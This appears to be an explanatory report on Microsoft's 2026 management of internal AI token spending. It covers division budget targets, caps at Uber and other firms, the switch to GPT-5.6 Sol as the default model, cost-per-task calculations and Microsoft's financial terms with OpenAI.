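Business Insider also compared AI spending with the spreadsheet's pay data and found no meaningful link with an employee's bonus rating, raise or chance of promotion, TNW reports. The best available evidence therefore suggests that tokenmaxxing didn't help careers at Microsoft.

The finding has limits besides how the sample was selected. Bonuses and promotions reflect a year's work or more, while the AI column covers four weeks. Depending on how Business Insider did the calculation, a few very large entries can also hide a weak relationship among everyone else. Managers could also have marked down the few people who hardly used AI and treated everyone else alike. Spending $3,000 would then bring no more reward than spending $300, and the overall correlation would be close to zero despite the penalty for low use. The engineer who spoke to Gergely was worried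 about this kind of penalty.

In one reported case, Microsoft reduced an employee's stock award. According to Niiranen's page, the New York Times described a memo about the case on 6 November 2026. The reasons included not consistently showing speed and a willingness to experiment, "including with AI". A shorter summary on the same page says Microsoft cut the award partly over "AI experimentation", which makes AI sound more central. In the longer version, AI is one example of experimenting, and speed is a separate complaint. It isn't possible to tell from this second-hand account how much AI contributed to the decision.

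The two reports can both be true. TNW lists bonuses, raises and promotions among the outcomes that Business Insider compared with AI spending, but not stock awards. In April 2026, Microsoft also stopped requiring managers to tie stock grants directly to cash bonuses, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. A manager could therefore reduce an employee's stock award without reducing the bonus to match. Willingness to experiment also differs from spending, because an employee may try a new tool every week but use few tokens, or may use millions by leaving an agent running all night on a familiar job.

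Microsoft may have rewarded heavy use mainly with the visibility of a place on the ranking, while leaving staff to guess how a low figure would affect them. The engineer who padded their token count did so out of fear, without knowing what the consequences of a low one would be. That fear is easy to understand at a company that cut about 4,800 jobs in July 2026, although Microsoft said it hadn't replaced those workers with AI.

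The pressure to use AI continued after Parikh's memo. In November, Microsoft workers published an open letter saying, "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse" (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*). The following month, Nadella was still complaining that not every team had "got the memo" on AI (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*).

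## Budget targets and spending displays

Since July 2026, each Microsoft division has had an "AI token budget target", and employees have been able to track what their own AI use costs. Press reports of the internal Copilot guidelines agree on both points but differ on how strict the targets are.

July is also the first month of Microsoft's financial year. TNW noted that the company's deadline for engineers to stop using Claude Code, 30 June, fell at the end of the previous financial year. The targets may therefore have been part of ordinary annual budgeting rather than an emergency measure.

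### Cap or target

TNW wrote that every division now has a "spending cap", and 404 Media reported "new limits" on what engineers can spend. *Microsoft ограничивает использование ИИ-инструментов сотрудниками* (2026), from the Russian publisher Открытые системы, described a strictly fixed pool of tokens for each division, which Microsoft would later adjust to the division's needs and budget. But Ynetnews reported in late August that Microsoft was not known to have set a hard ceiling for individual engineers.

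These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can limit a division's spending without limiting any one person in it. The evidence supports targets for divisions and no known cap for individuals. Even for divisions, "cap" is stronger than the reported wording. Microsoft expects a division to keep to its target, while a hard cap would stop access or make people ask for more. The guidelines use the word "target", and no outlet has quoted a passage about cutting anyone off. 404 Media's word "limits" deserves some weight because its journalists saw the documents, but it could easily describe a target that managers enforce.

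According to the guidelines, "there is no target spend value being shared at this time", and many engineers spend between hundreds and a few thousand dollars a month. The quoted wording could mean that Microsoft is keeping the divisions' targets from staff or that it hasn't given individuals a target. The second reading fits better because the rest of the passage is about individuals. Either way, engineers who can see their own spending still don't know how much would be too much.

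Nobody outside Microsoft knows how large the targets are, whether they are monthly or annual, whether they cover tools other than Copilot, or which teams are exempt. It is also unclear what happens when a division overspends. Its head might have to explain the excess, take money from another part of the budget or restrict staff use of AI. These consequences matter more than whether the limits are called targets, because without them the targets would be little more than spending forecasts.

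No known report from September to early December 2026 describes Microsoft tightening or loosening the budgets. Microsoft could have changed them without anyone outside the company noticing, and 听雨 reported in August that more restrictions might follow.

### Showing people what they spend

A spending display is cheap and doesn't stop anyone from working. It is most useful when the engineer can still act on it. Uber, the ride-hailing company, shows its engineers the running cost of an AI session in the terminal where they work (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*). An engineer who sees the cost climbing can start a fresh session or tell the agent to stop. A monthly total arrives too late for that and doesn't show which task was expensive. Uber also has a dashboard that flags more than a dozen kinds of wasted spending, according to its engineering post of 27 August 2026.

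Spending displays can also push spending up. An engineer who spends $60 a month may conclude that she is falling behind when she reads in the guidelines that many colleagues spend hundreds or thousands. At Salesforce, developers who could see one another's spending aimed slightly above the average. Microsoft's ranking of heavy users encouraged the tokenmaxxing that the company now discourages. The effect of a display therefore depends heavily on what employees think their managers want.

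Who can see the spending figures also matters. The guidelines, as quoted, mention only employees tracking their own spending. According to its product roadmap (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft launched a dashboard for customers in July 2026 that by default shows GitHub Copilot spending to managers with at least five direct reports. It is not known whether Microsoft's own managers use it.

### Budgets shared by a division

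The head of a division probably knows better than the finance department which work should get more tokens. A shared budget lets her direct tokens to that work, and heavy users can use what light users leave unused.

Suppose a division of 1,000 engineers has a budget of $500,000 a month, or $500 each. If 950 of them spend $300 each and the other 50 spend $5,000 each, the total is $535,000. The division is 7% over budget, although 95% of its engineers spent well below $500.

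The heavy users have little reason to hold back. An engineer who spends another $1,000 gets all the benefit of the extra agent work, while the division's remaining budget shrinks by only $1 per person. If everyone reasons this way, the money runs out early even though they would all prefer it to last, a problem economists call the tragedy of the commons.

If the example division had a hard cap and spent at a steady rate, it would run out of budget on the 28th day of a 30-day month. All 1,000 engineers would then lose access, including the 950 who had used little. With a target, they would keep working, and the head of the division would have to explain the $35,000 overspend.

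The end of a budget period can also distort spending. If unspent money lapses, or if next year's budget depends on this year's spending, a division has a reason to use up what remains. Coding agents make that easy, because an engineer can start dozens of long tasks in an afternoon. When the budget is nearly spent, staff may put off useful work until the next period or hurry to use tokens before their colleagues do. Microsoft's targets could produce either effect, depending on rules that remain unknown.

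A warning before the money runs out avoids some of this. Where customers pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot by use, an administrator can set a budget for a department and receive "soft alerts" by email (Microsoft, 2025). A manager then has time to find out whether the heavy spending is worthwhile.

Alerts can also flag spending that doesn't come from any one employee's use. Amazon spent $1.8 million, far more than planned, on an internal system that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings, TechRadar reported. A project like that could easily go unnoticed on a display of each engineer's own use.

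### Caps on individuals

Uber's cap is the best documented, though reports differ on what it covers. ITPro reports a limit of $1,500 a month per employee, while InfoQ (2026) reports $1,500 per developer. But Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) cites an Uber spokesperson as saying that the limit applies to each tool separately, so an employee who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month. The cap covers all employees but only agentic coding software.

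Uber staff can ask permission to exceed their cap, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*. Tesla's cap is lower, at $200 a week or about $870 a month, according to Hyrax's *When AI Coding Budgets Break*. That software vendor's blog post is the only source here for the amount.

A personal cap limits how much one runaway agent can spend, but it does little to protect the company's total budget. According to Hyrax, Uber has roughly 38,000 employees. If all of them reached the limit on a single tool, the bill would be $57 million a month.

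Uber set its limit high enough not to restrict most ordinary work. At the prices in the earlier worked example, $1,500 would pay for about 430 tasks of 80 calls each, or more than 20 every working day. The limit would still affect some developers, since InfoQ reports that individual developers' costs had reached $2,000 a month by early 2026. At Microsoft, the same limit would be five times the median in the staff pay spreadsheet, but it would restrict the engineers whom the guidelines describe as spending a few thousand dollars.

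Some of those engineers may be doing in-depth work, like the Shopify employees with the most expensive tokens. A cap applies equally to them and to someone who left an agent running. It may also stop an agent halfway through a task, when the company has paid for work it can't use. If each tool has its own cap, the engineer can continue in another, but the company pays full price for the new agent to read the files again.

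### Approvals and withdrawn tools

A company can instead require approval for its most expensive models. This makes engineers consider whether they need one, but if an engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, waiting half an hour for approval costs $50. That is more than the roughly $35 an 80-call task would cost at ten times the prices in the worked example. Approval makes more sense for a project that will use thousands of dollars of tokens than for a single bug. The approver also has to judge in advance how much a task will need, which experts did poorly in the study by Bai and colleagues. Microsoft isn't known to require approval.

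A company that withdraws a tool stops paying for it at once. Microsoft withdrew Claude Code from most of the people using it in its Experiences and Devices group. The telecoms company AT&T has limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, according to a report in The Information cited in *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). But if engineers move to another agent and use just as many tokens, a company saves only the difference in price, and it loses whatever the old tool did better.

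### Limits at other companies

Most of the other companies that journalists group with Microsoft have disclosed much less than Uber, and their measures differ in kind.

The consultancy Accenture told staff in June to use AI less for basic tasks, ITPro reported. ITPro linked this to the company's "soaring token spend", but in 404 Media's account of a leaked recording, the phrase described what Accenture was seeing across the industry, so it doesn't show how fast Accenture's own bill was rising. 404 Media added that in many cases the heavy users were non-technical staff doing simple work, whom a cap on coding tools would miss.

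The German software company SAP stopped most hiring and travel because of the cost of AI but exempted AI-related spending, 404 Media reported. SAP was therefore cutting other expenses to pay for AI, whereas a token budget limits spending on AI itself.

Amazon told engineers in new guidelines that AI use is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. That is close to Parikh's message. Amazon had already closed its ranking of heavy users.

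| Company | Reported measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Targets for divisions, personal spending display | Not shared | TechRadar |
| Uber | Cap per employee and tool, with exceptions on request | $1,500 a month | Bloomberg, PYMNTS |
| Tesla | Cap per employee | $200 a week | Hyrax |
| Walmart | Cap | Not reported | Constantin |
| Meta | Reduced staff spending on Anthropic's and other tools | Not reported | Constantin |
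| AT&T | Less access to GitHub Copilot for some staff | Not reported | Constantin |
| Amazon | Guidelines against chasing usage | None reported | Tom's Hardware |
| Accenture | Request to use AI less for basic tasks | None reported | ITPro |
| SAP | Freeze on most hiring and travel, with AI exempt | None reported | 404 Media |

OpenAI seems content to let its researchers spend far more. ITPro reports that they use about $600 of tokens a day on average, and that some use over $7,000. The average comes to $12,000 in a month of 20 working days, eight times Uber's cap for one tool.

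### Results at Uber

Uber is the only company in the table with detailed published results. It used up its 2026 AI budget early in the year. Mills says this happened in the first quarter and calls it the IT budget, while Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* says the full-year AI budget was gone within the first four months. Uber was therefore spending at three or four times the planned rate. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company was "back to the drawing board".

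This doesn't prove that Uber's engineers were wasting tokens, since the main problem may have been the budget forecast. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

Uber now breaks its spending down into six terms:

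total cost = number of users × sessions each × turns in a session × model requests in a turn × tokens in a request × token price

It wants the first two to grow, so it looks for savings in the others. Because the terms are multiplied together, cutting turns, requests and tokens by 10% each would lower the total by 27%.

Several of Uber's changes reduce the cost of context. It extended the life of its prompt cache from five minutes to an hour because engineers often paused for longer than five minutes. An engineer who returns after ten minutes still gets the discount on repeated text. Uber also limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. At the worked example's price for cached input, the input for a call costs 8 cents at 400,000 tokens and 20 cents at a million. Uber's software also no longer loads the descriptions of certain tools into every session.

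The company also sends smaller tasks to cheaper models, and Neppalli Naga credited experiments with open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves.

Between February and August 2026, the number of Uber employees using agents each week rose sevenfold, and their weekly requests rose 9.4-fold. Total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. Uber also tracked costs with one model held constant, to separate its own improvements from the effects of changing models. The cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its April peak, and the cost per session fell by 52% from its June peak.

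These are good results, but Mills's headline that Uber "cuts AI costs" fits the cost per request better than the total. Uber says its chart shows costs fluctuating but rising overall between February and August. Measuring from a peak also makes a fall look larger. A 34% fall in the cost per request offsets only about a 50% rise in requests. If requests have grown faster than that since April, cheaper models or a different mix of work must account for the rest.

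It is hard to tell how much the $1,500 cap contributed to Uber's stable spending. Uber introduced the cap in the months before June, while it was making other changes, and attributes the stability to "optimizations across the board". The figures also don't establish what the work was worth. Agents now account for more than 70% of the code changes that Uber's engineers submit for review, but that share measures activity rather than value.

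Many of Uber's savings came from the software's settings and didn't depend on engineers choosing to spend less. Microsoft makes Copilot, so it is well placed to save money the same way.

### Why Germany may require an agreement

In Germany, Microsoft may need the consent of employee representatives before it can show staff their individual spending. Many German workplaces have a works council elected by employees. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which means the employer and the council have to agree on them. If they can't, a conciliation committee decides.

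The rule can apply even if an employer wants only to control costs. Since 1975, as TNW explains, Germany's Federal Labour Court has applied it to any system that an employer could use for monitoring, whatever its purpose. Even spreadsheets and calendars have fallen under the rule.

A display of each person's AI spending very probably qualifies. It links an amount to a named employee, and a manager could use it to infer how much they use AI or to compare them with colleagues. A personal cap would raise the same issue, since the company has to record each employee's spending to enforce it. A total for a large division reveals much less about any one person, but the system that produces it may still hold individual records.

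TNW concludes that Microsoft's tool would need a works agreement before it reached employees in Germany. TNW doesn't report whether Microsoft has one or has introduced the tool there.

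## GPT-5.6 Sol as the default model

A new default model changes the cost of a task even for engineers who never opened Parikh's memo, while a budget target relies on staff to find their own ways of spending less. At OpenAI's list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol cost as much per token as its predecessor and 2.5 times as much as the next model down in its family, although several outlets called Microsoft's new default cheaper. If the switch saved money, Sol must have needed fewer tokens, replaced a more expensive rival, or cost Microsoft less than the list price.

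### What the switch covers

Microsoft hasn't said which model was the default before, and press accounts of the memo don't name it. The last known guidance dates from June 2025, when Microsoft's developer division recommended Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for GitHub Copilot, citing its own benchmarks, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft reportedly favors Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5*. The division kept that recommendation after OpenAI released GPT-5. But the recommendation was 14 months old when Parikh wrote his memo, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models since. By July 2026 the default could have been a newer Claude model, an older OpenAI model or a setting that picks a model automatically.

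Sol reached GitHub Copilot on 9 July, so Microsoft probably made the switch in the four weeks before the memo became public.

Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences in May, about six months after opening the tool to thousands of developers, project managers, designers and other staff. The cancellations moved engineers to Copilot CLI, but Copilot also offers Claude models, so engineers could have kept using Claude. Making GPT-5.6 Sol the default in August made that less likely.

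Reports differ on how widely the new default applies. TechRadar described Sol as the default "for internal use", ITPro as the default for engineers, and TNW as Microsoft's default internal AI model. Ynetnews gave the broadest account, reporting that Sol had become the default in GitHub Copilot "and other company workflows". The narrowest version is the best supported, because Microsoft's spokesperson confirmed only that Sol was the default for GitHub Copilot inside the company. References to workloads probably come from Parikh's case for OpenAI's models, relayed by IT之家, in which he was explaining the switch, not listing the tools it covers.

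Parikh asked engineers to keep Sol in most cases, but no technical restriction prevents them from choosing another model.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, has its own default model. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* reports that this default also moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, two months after Microsoft had given it to Claude in several of the same programs. That change affects Microsoft's customers, while Parikh's memo concerned its own staff.

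### Sol's place in the GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in a limited preview on 26 June 2026 (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and made it generally available on 9 July. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), calls Sol the family's flagship. The number in the model's name identifies its generation, and "Sol" identifies its tier, which ranks above Terra and Luna. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, places the model roughly level with those that carried no extra name in earlier GPT-5 families, such as GPT-5.5.

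When GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, added the GPT-5.6 family to Copilot, it called Terra the "balanced default". Microsoft gave its own engineers a more powerful default, Sol, than the one GitHub suggested to customers for ordinary work.

OpenAI also advised businesses to use Sol more sparingly than Parikh recommended. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published five days before the memo leaked, the company suggested that a programming team might use Sol to resolve uncertainties and plan the work, then hand well-specified changes and tests to Luna.

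### What Sol cost in August

Sol launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that Sol got no cut. Sol's price fell to $4 and $20 on 21 August, according to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI called this a promotional price and promised it until at least 21 November.

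Parikh's memo became public 17 days before that cut, so a lower price for Sol can't explain why reporters called the new default cheaper.

The table applies these prices to the earlier 40-call task, with 3.14 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. Cached input prices come from OpenAI's reference page and a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. For GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal input price to put text into the cache, and the last column includes that charge.

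| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, to 20 August | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $16.90 | $3.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $13.36 | $2.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $6.76 | $1.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.68 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $16.90 | $3.39 |

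In early August, Sol cost slightly more than GPT-5.5 for the same token use because of the new charge for filling the cache. It cost 25 times as much as Luna, so a team that wanted only the lowest price per token would have picked Luna.

The same task costs $3.56 at Sol's prices, up from $1.27 at the illustrative prices in the earlier example. The median of $300 over 28 days in the staff pay spreadsheet would therefore cover about four tasks each working day, compared with about a dozen at the illustrative prices.

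Sol accepts about a million tokens of context, but when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. In the example, the context would pass that threshold on the 86th call. If the higher rate also applies to cached text, the price per call would then jump from about 18 cents to about 35 cents. An engineer can avoid the increase by starting a new session or letting the agent summarise its context before it reaches the threshold.

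### Price per token and tokens per task

A model can be cheaper because it has a lower price per token or because it uses fewer tokens for the same task, and press coverage tends to conflate the two. Parikh's phrase "more impact per token" suggests the second, as does OpenAI's marketing claim of "more useful work from every token".

Each call resends the earlier context, so the bill can fall by a larger percentage than the number of calls. Fabian Hedin, a co-founder of the app-building company Lovable, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that GPT-5.6 needed roughly 25% fewer steps than the previous model. If Sol finished the example task in 30 calls where GPT-5.5 needed 40, the bill with caching would fall from $3.39 to $2.47, or 27%, although Sol's list price was no lower. OpenAI chose to publish Lovable's testimonial, so the figure may be better than most users would see.

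Comparing output tokens alone can overstate the saving. Output accounts for $1.20 of the $3.56 that the example task costs on Sol. Halving the output would save 60 cents directly, about 17% of the bill, plus a little more because later prompts would be shorter.

Sol's performance and cost also depend on its reasoning effort setting. Developers can choose among six levels, from none to max, and the default is medium. OpenAI used max for some of its best published results. More effort generally means more tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. None of the reports on the memo mention which level Microsoft set for its staff, so the benchmark scores and costs for Sol at max may not match what Microsoft's engineers get.

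### Sol against the Claude models

Copilot users could choose Claude models in August, but coverage of the memo doesn't list which ones Microsoft's staff had. OpenAI compared Sol with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Coding Agent Index in the first row comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and combines tests of writing code, using a command line and working in real codebases. DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro test longer software engineering tasks.

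| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | 80 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 59% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 80% | 69.2% |

Sol leads on the first two tests and trails both Claude models on the third, where Fable 5 is 15 points ahead. OpenAI's explanation was an audit, published the day before the launch, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The programmer Willison found the timing amusing. Broken tasks make a test less trustworthy, but every model was tested on the same ones, so they alone don't explain Fable 5's large lead.

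Willison, who had early access to Sol, judged it very competent but had not so far found it better than Fable 5 at complex coding. One programmer's impression is weak evidence, but together with the mixed scores it suggests that Microsoft's engineers saw little change in quality if they moved from Fable 5 to Sol. Those who moved from Opus 4.8 probably saw an improvement on most work.

Sol and Fable 5 differ more clearly in cost. On the Coding Agent Index, Sol at max effort beat Fable 5 by 2.8 points. It also cost about a third less, finished in under half the time and produced fewer than half as many output tokens. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, which also covers science and general reasoning, Sol came within a point of Fable 5 at roughly half the cost. OpenAI chose which of these results to publish, and its cost estimates are based partly on simulations that it warns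 may differ substantially from real use.

OpenAI already had a cost advantage before Sol. The investor Tunguz reported in June that Artificial Analysis spent $3,357 running its Intelligence Index with GPT-5.5 and $4,685 with Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was 28% cheaper, and the two models scored within a point of each other. Most of the index isn't about coding, so the cost gap on Microsoft's work could be larger or smaller.

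If Microsoft's previous default was one of these Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol is probably "cheaper" per task, to use the reporters' word. If it was GPT-5.5, any saving had to come from Sol taking fewer steps.

None of this explains why Microsoft preferred Sol to Terra. According to OpenAI's figures for the Coding Agent Index, Terra cost about a quarter as much as Fable 5 at launch, while Sol cost about two-thirds as much. After the July price cut, Terra would have cost roughly 30% as much as Sol, with a score 2.6 points lower.

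### The cost of a finished task

A company that compares models needs to know what it pays for each task that ends in usable code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A costs $7 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while model B costs $4 and succeeds 50% of the time. If an engineer repeats a task until it works, the average cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate:

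- Model A: $7 ÷ 0.8 = $8.75
- Model B: $4 ÷ 0.5 = $8.00

Model B looks slightly better, but as with the routine fix discussed earlier, failures also take up the engineer's time. If p is the success rate, there are (1 − p) ÷ p failures for every success, which is 0.25 for model A and 1 for model B. Let each failure also take $10 of the engineer's time:

- Model A: $8.75 + 0.25 × $10 = $11.25
- Model B: $8.00 + 1 × $10 = $18.00

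The two models cost the same when a failure takes $1 of the engineer's time, which is 36 seconds at $100 an hour. If failures take longer than that to sort out, the more expensive model costs less overall.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. A sensible engineer would therefore switch to A after B's first failure. If A still succeeds on 80% of the tasks B fails, her average cost is $4 + $5 + $5.63 = $14.63, which is more than she would have spent by starting with A.

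This is the best argument for an expensive default, and Parikh may have had something like it in mind. Whether it favours Sol over Terra depends on how much more often Sol succeeds. Treating their Coding Agent Index scores, 80% and 77.4%, as success rates and using the costs of the 40-call task, $3.56 and $1.42, gives a rough cost per success of $4.45 for Sol and $1.84 for Terra, not counting anyone's time. Sol fails only slightly less often, so each failure would have to cost about $62, or 37 minutes of an engineer's time, before Sol became cheaper.

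Some failures do take 37 minutes or more to fix. A bug that passes the tests and reaches customers can take days to trace. Microsoft's codebases are also large and old, and the gap between the models may be wider on tasks harder than those in the index. For routine changes, though, 37 minutes per failure is a lot, and on list prices alone Terra looks like the better default. Microsoft may have chosen Sol because it pays prices set by its agreement with OpenAI rather than list prices.

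### How a default changes behaviour

Most people leave a setting alone unless they have a reason to change it. Choosing a model takes some effort, and many engineers will treat the default as a recommendation from someone who has compared the options. At Microsoft the default was an explicit recommendation, since an executive vice president had asked staff to keep it. Engineers can still switch, but doing so now calls for a justification.

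Microsoft also uses defaults this way with customers. According to its notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the company made OpenAI-operated models available in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 9 July, switched off at first. On 24 July it turned them on for every organisation whose administrators hadn't opted out. When GitHub retires models from Copilot, the replacements switch on automatically unless an administrator has disabled that setting, KBY Technologies reports. Neither example shows how many people would have chosen differently.

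No outlet has reported what share of Microsoft's engineers stayed with Sol. Even a high share could mean a modest saving, because the people most likely to pick their own model are also likely to be heavy users. In the earlier hypothetical division, 950 engineers spend $300 a month each and 50 spend $5,000 each. A new default that cut the cost of every task by a third would save the division about $178,000 a month if everyone used it. If the 50 heavy users kept their old model, the saving would fall to $95,000, even though 95% of the engineers had accepted the default.

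People may also run more tasks when each one costs less. An engineer whose sessions become a third cheaper may start two more. Parikh would not necessarily have minded, since he assumed that Copilot use would keep growing, but the division's total spending then wouldn't reflect the lower cost per task.

### Whether Sol is still the default

Since August, no one has publicly confirmed which model is the staff default. Parikh wrote that CoreAI would change its defaults as models and products changed, and both had changed several times by early December.

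GitHub added GPT-6.1 Sol to Copilot on 29 September. The company said that in early testing the new model completed tasks reliably with noticeably fewer tokens and steps than the GPT-5.6 family. That is the quality Parikh said he wanted, so GPT-6.1 Sol was an obvious candidate to replace GPT-5.6 Sol as the default.

On 17 November Microsoft announced its own coding model, MAI Code 2, and a lighter version, and added both to GitHub Copilot the same day. Microsoft says that MAI Code 2 delivers 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's performance at 40% of the cost, based on a discounted price (송, 2026, *코파일럿 MAI Code 2, 비용 40%에 GPT-6.1 Sol 성능 98%…할인가 기준*). The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that Microsoft no longer regarded GPT-5.6 Sol as the standard.

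Three days later, Microsoft added GPT-6.2 Sol and a model called GPT-6.2 Astra to Microsoft Copilot, where customers can use them for drafts in Word or for longer tasks (Microsoft, *Available today*, 2026). That announcement concerns the office product and does not affect which models Microsoft's engineers use in GitHub Copilot.

Microsoft has therefore probably replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its internal default, or soon will, but no outlet has reported a change.

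## What Microsoft pays for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and its own models

At list prices, GPT-5.6 Terra looks like a better default than Sol for routine programming. But Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and reportedly pays nothing extra to use them, while it pays Anthropic for Claude. Switching from Claude to Sol could therefore save Microsoft much more than the difference in list prices.

The evidence comes from an article in The Information, summarised in October 2026 by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI* (not the Parikh who wrote the memo). In the summer of 2025 Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and its Copilot assistant, proposed paying Anthropic to make the assistant better. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna said, because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. The company's commercial chief objected to the price, but Lamanna persuaded Nadella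 with demonstrations in which Claude handled Excel's maths better and made better-looking slides.

By October 2026 Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to use its models in Copilot. OpenAI's models had caught up by then, and Lamanna was moving work back to them because Microsoft could run them for free.

### What a free model costs

"Free" here can only mean that Microsoft pays the developer nothing for each use. It still has to provide the chips and electricity.

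The 40-call task from the earlier examples cost $3.56 on Sol at August's list prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running it on Microsoft's servers costs the company $1.00. Suppose also that a Claude model has the same list price, that Microsoft gets a 20% discount on it, and that Anthropic provides the computing. The task then costs Microsoft $1.00 with Sol and $2.85 with Claude.

The licence also narrows the cost gap between Sol and Terra, because Microsoft pays only for the computing each model uses. If Terra needs 40 cents of computing for the task, Sol costs 60 cents more, compared with $2.14 more at list prices. Sol then becomes cheaper per finished task once each failure takes up about 10 minutes of an engineer's time, down from 37 minutes at list prices. Many failed programming tasks take longer than 10 minutes to sort out, so Sol may be a sensible default for Microsoft even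 if it would be an extravagant one for a customer.

The calculation changes if paying customers are waiting for the chips. If one of them would have paid $2.50 for the computing that the task used, Sol's advantage over Claude shrinks to 35 cents. There is some evidence that chips are scarce. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the AI chips (GPUs) it rents were arriving later than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

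### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. By 30 June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. It owned about 25% of OpenAI. The investment is already paid or promised, so it doesn't change with the number of tokens Microsoft's engineers use.

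Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their terms twice since the autumn of 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced the first new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, according to invest24's copy of the announcement. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

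Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the second set of changes in a joint statement on 27 April 2026.

| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Access for developers (the API) only on Azure, until AGI | Any cloud, but normally first on Azure |
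| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from reselling OpenAI's products | No revenue share |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of its revenue, with an end date tied to AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

Neither company is known to have changed these terms again by early December 2026.

The April changes followed Amazon's announcement that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn planned to use Amazon's AI chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

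Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a revenue share of about 20%, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and those payments continue. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts that share at about 20 cents per dollar of sales.

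The April amendment therefore made selling OpenAI's models more profitable for Microsoft, but it probably had little effect on the cost of staff use. An engineer using Copilot at work isn't buying anything on Azure, and according to Lamanna, OpenAI's models were already free to Microsoft in 2025.

The April statement mentions a licence to "models and products", but the price and any limits on internal use remain undisclosed. It is also not public whose servers run GPT-5.6 Sol for Microsoft's staff. If OpenAI runs it, as it does some models in Microsoft's office assistant, it may charge Microsoft for the computing, and Sol would then not be "free".

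### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

The known payments from OpenAI to Microsoft are far larger than those from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this revenue reached $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

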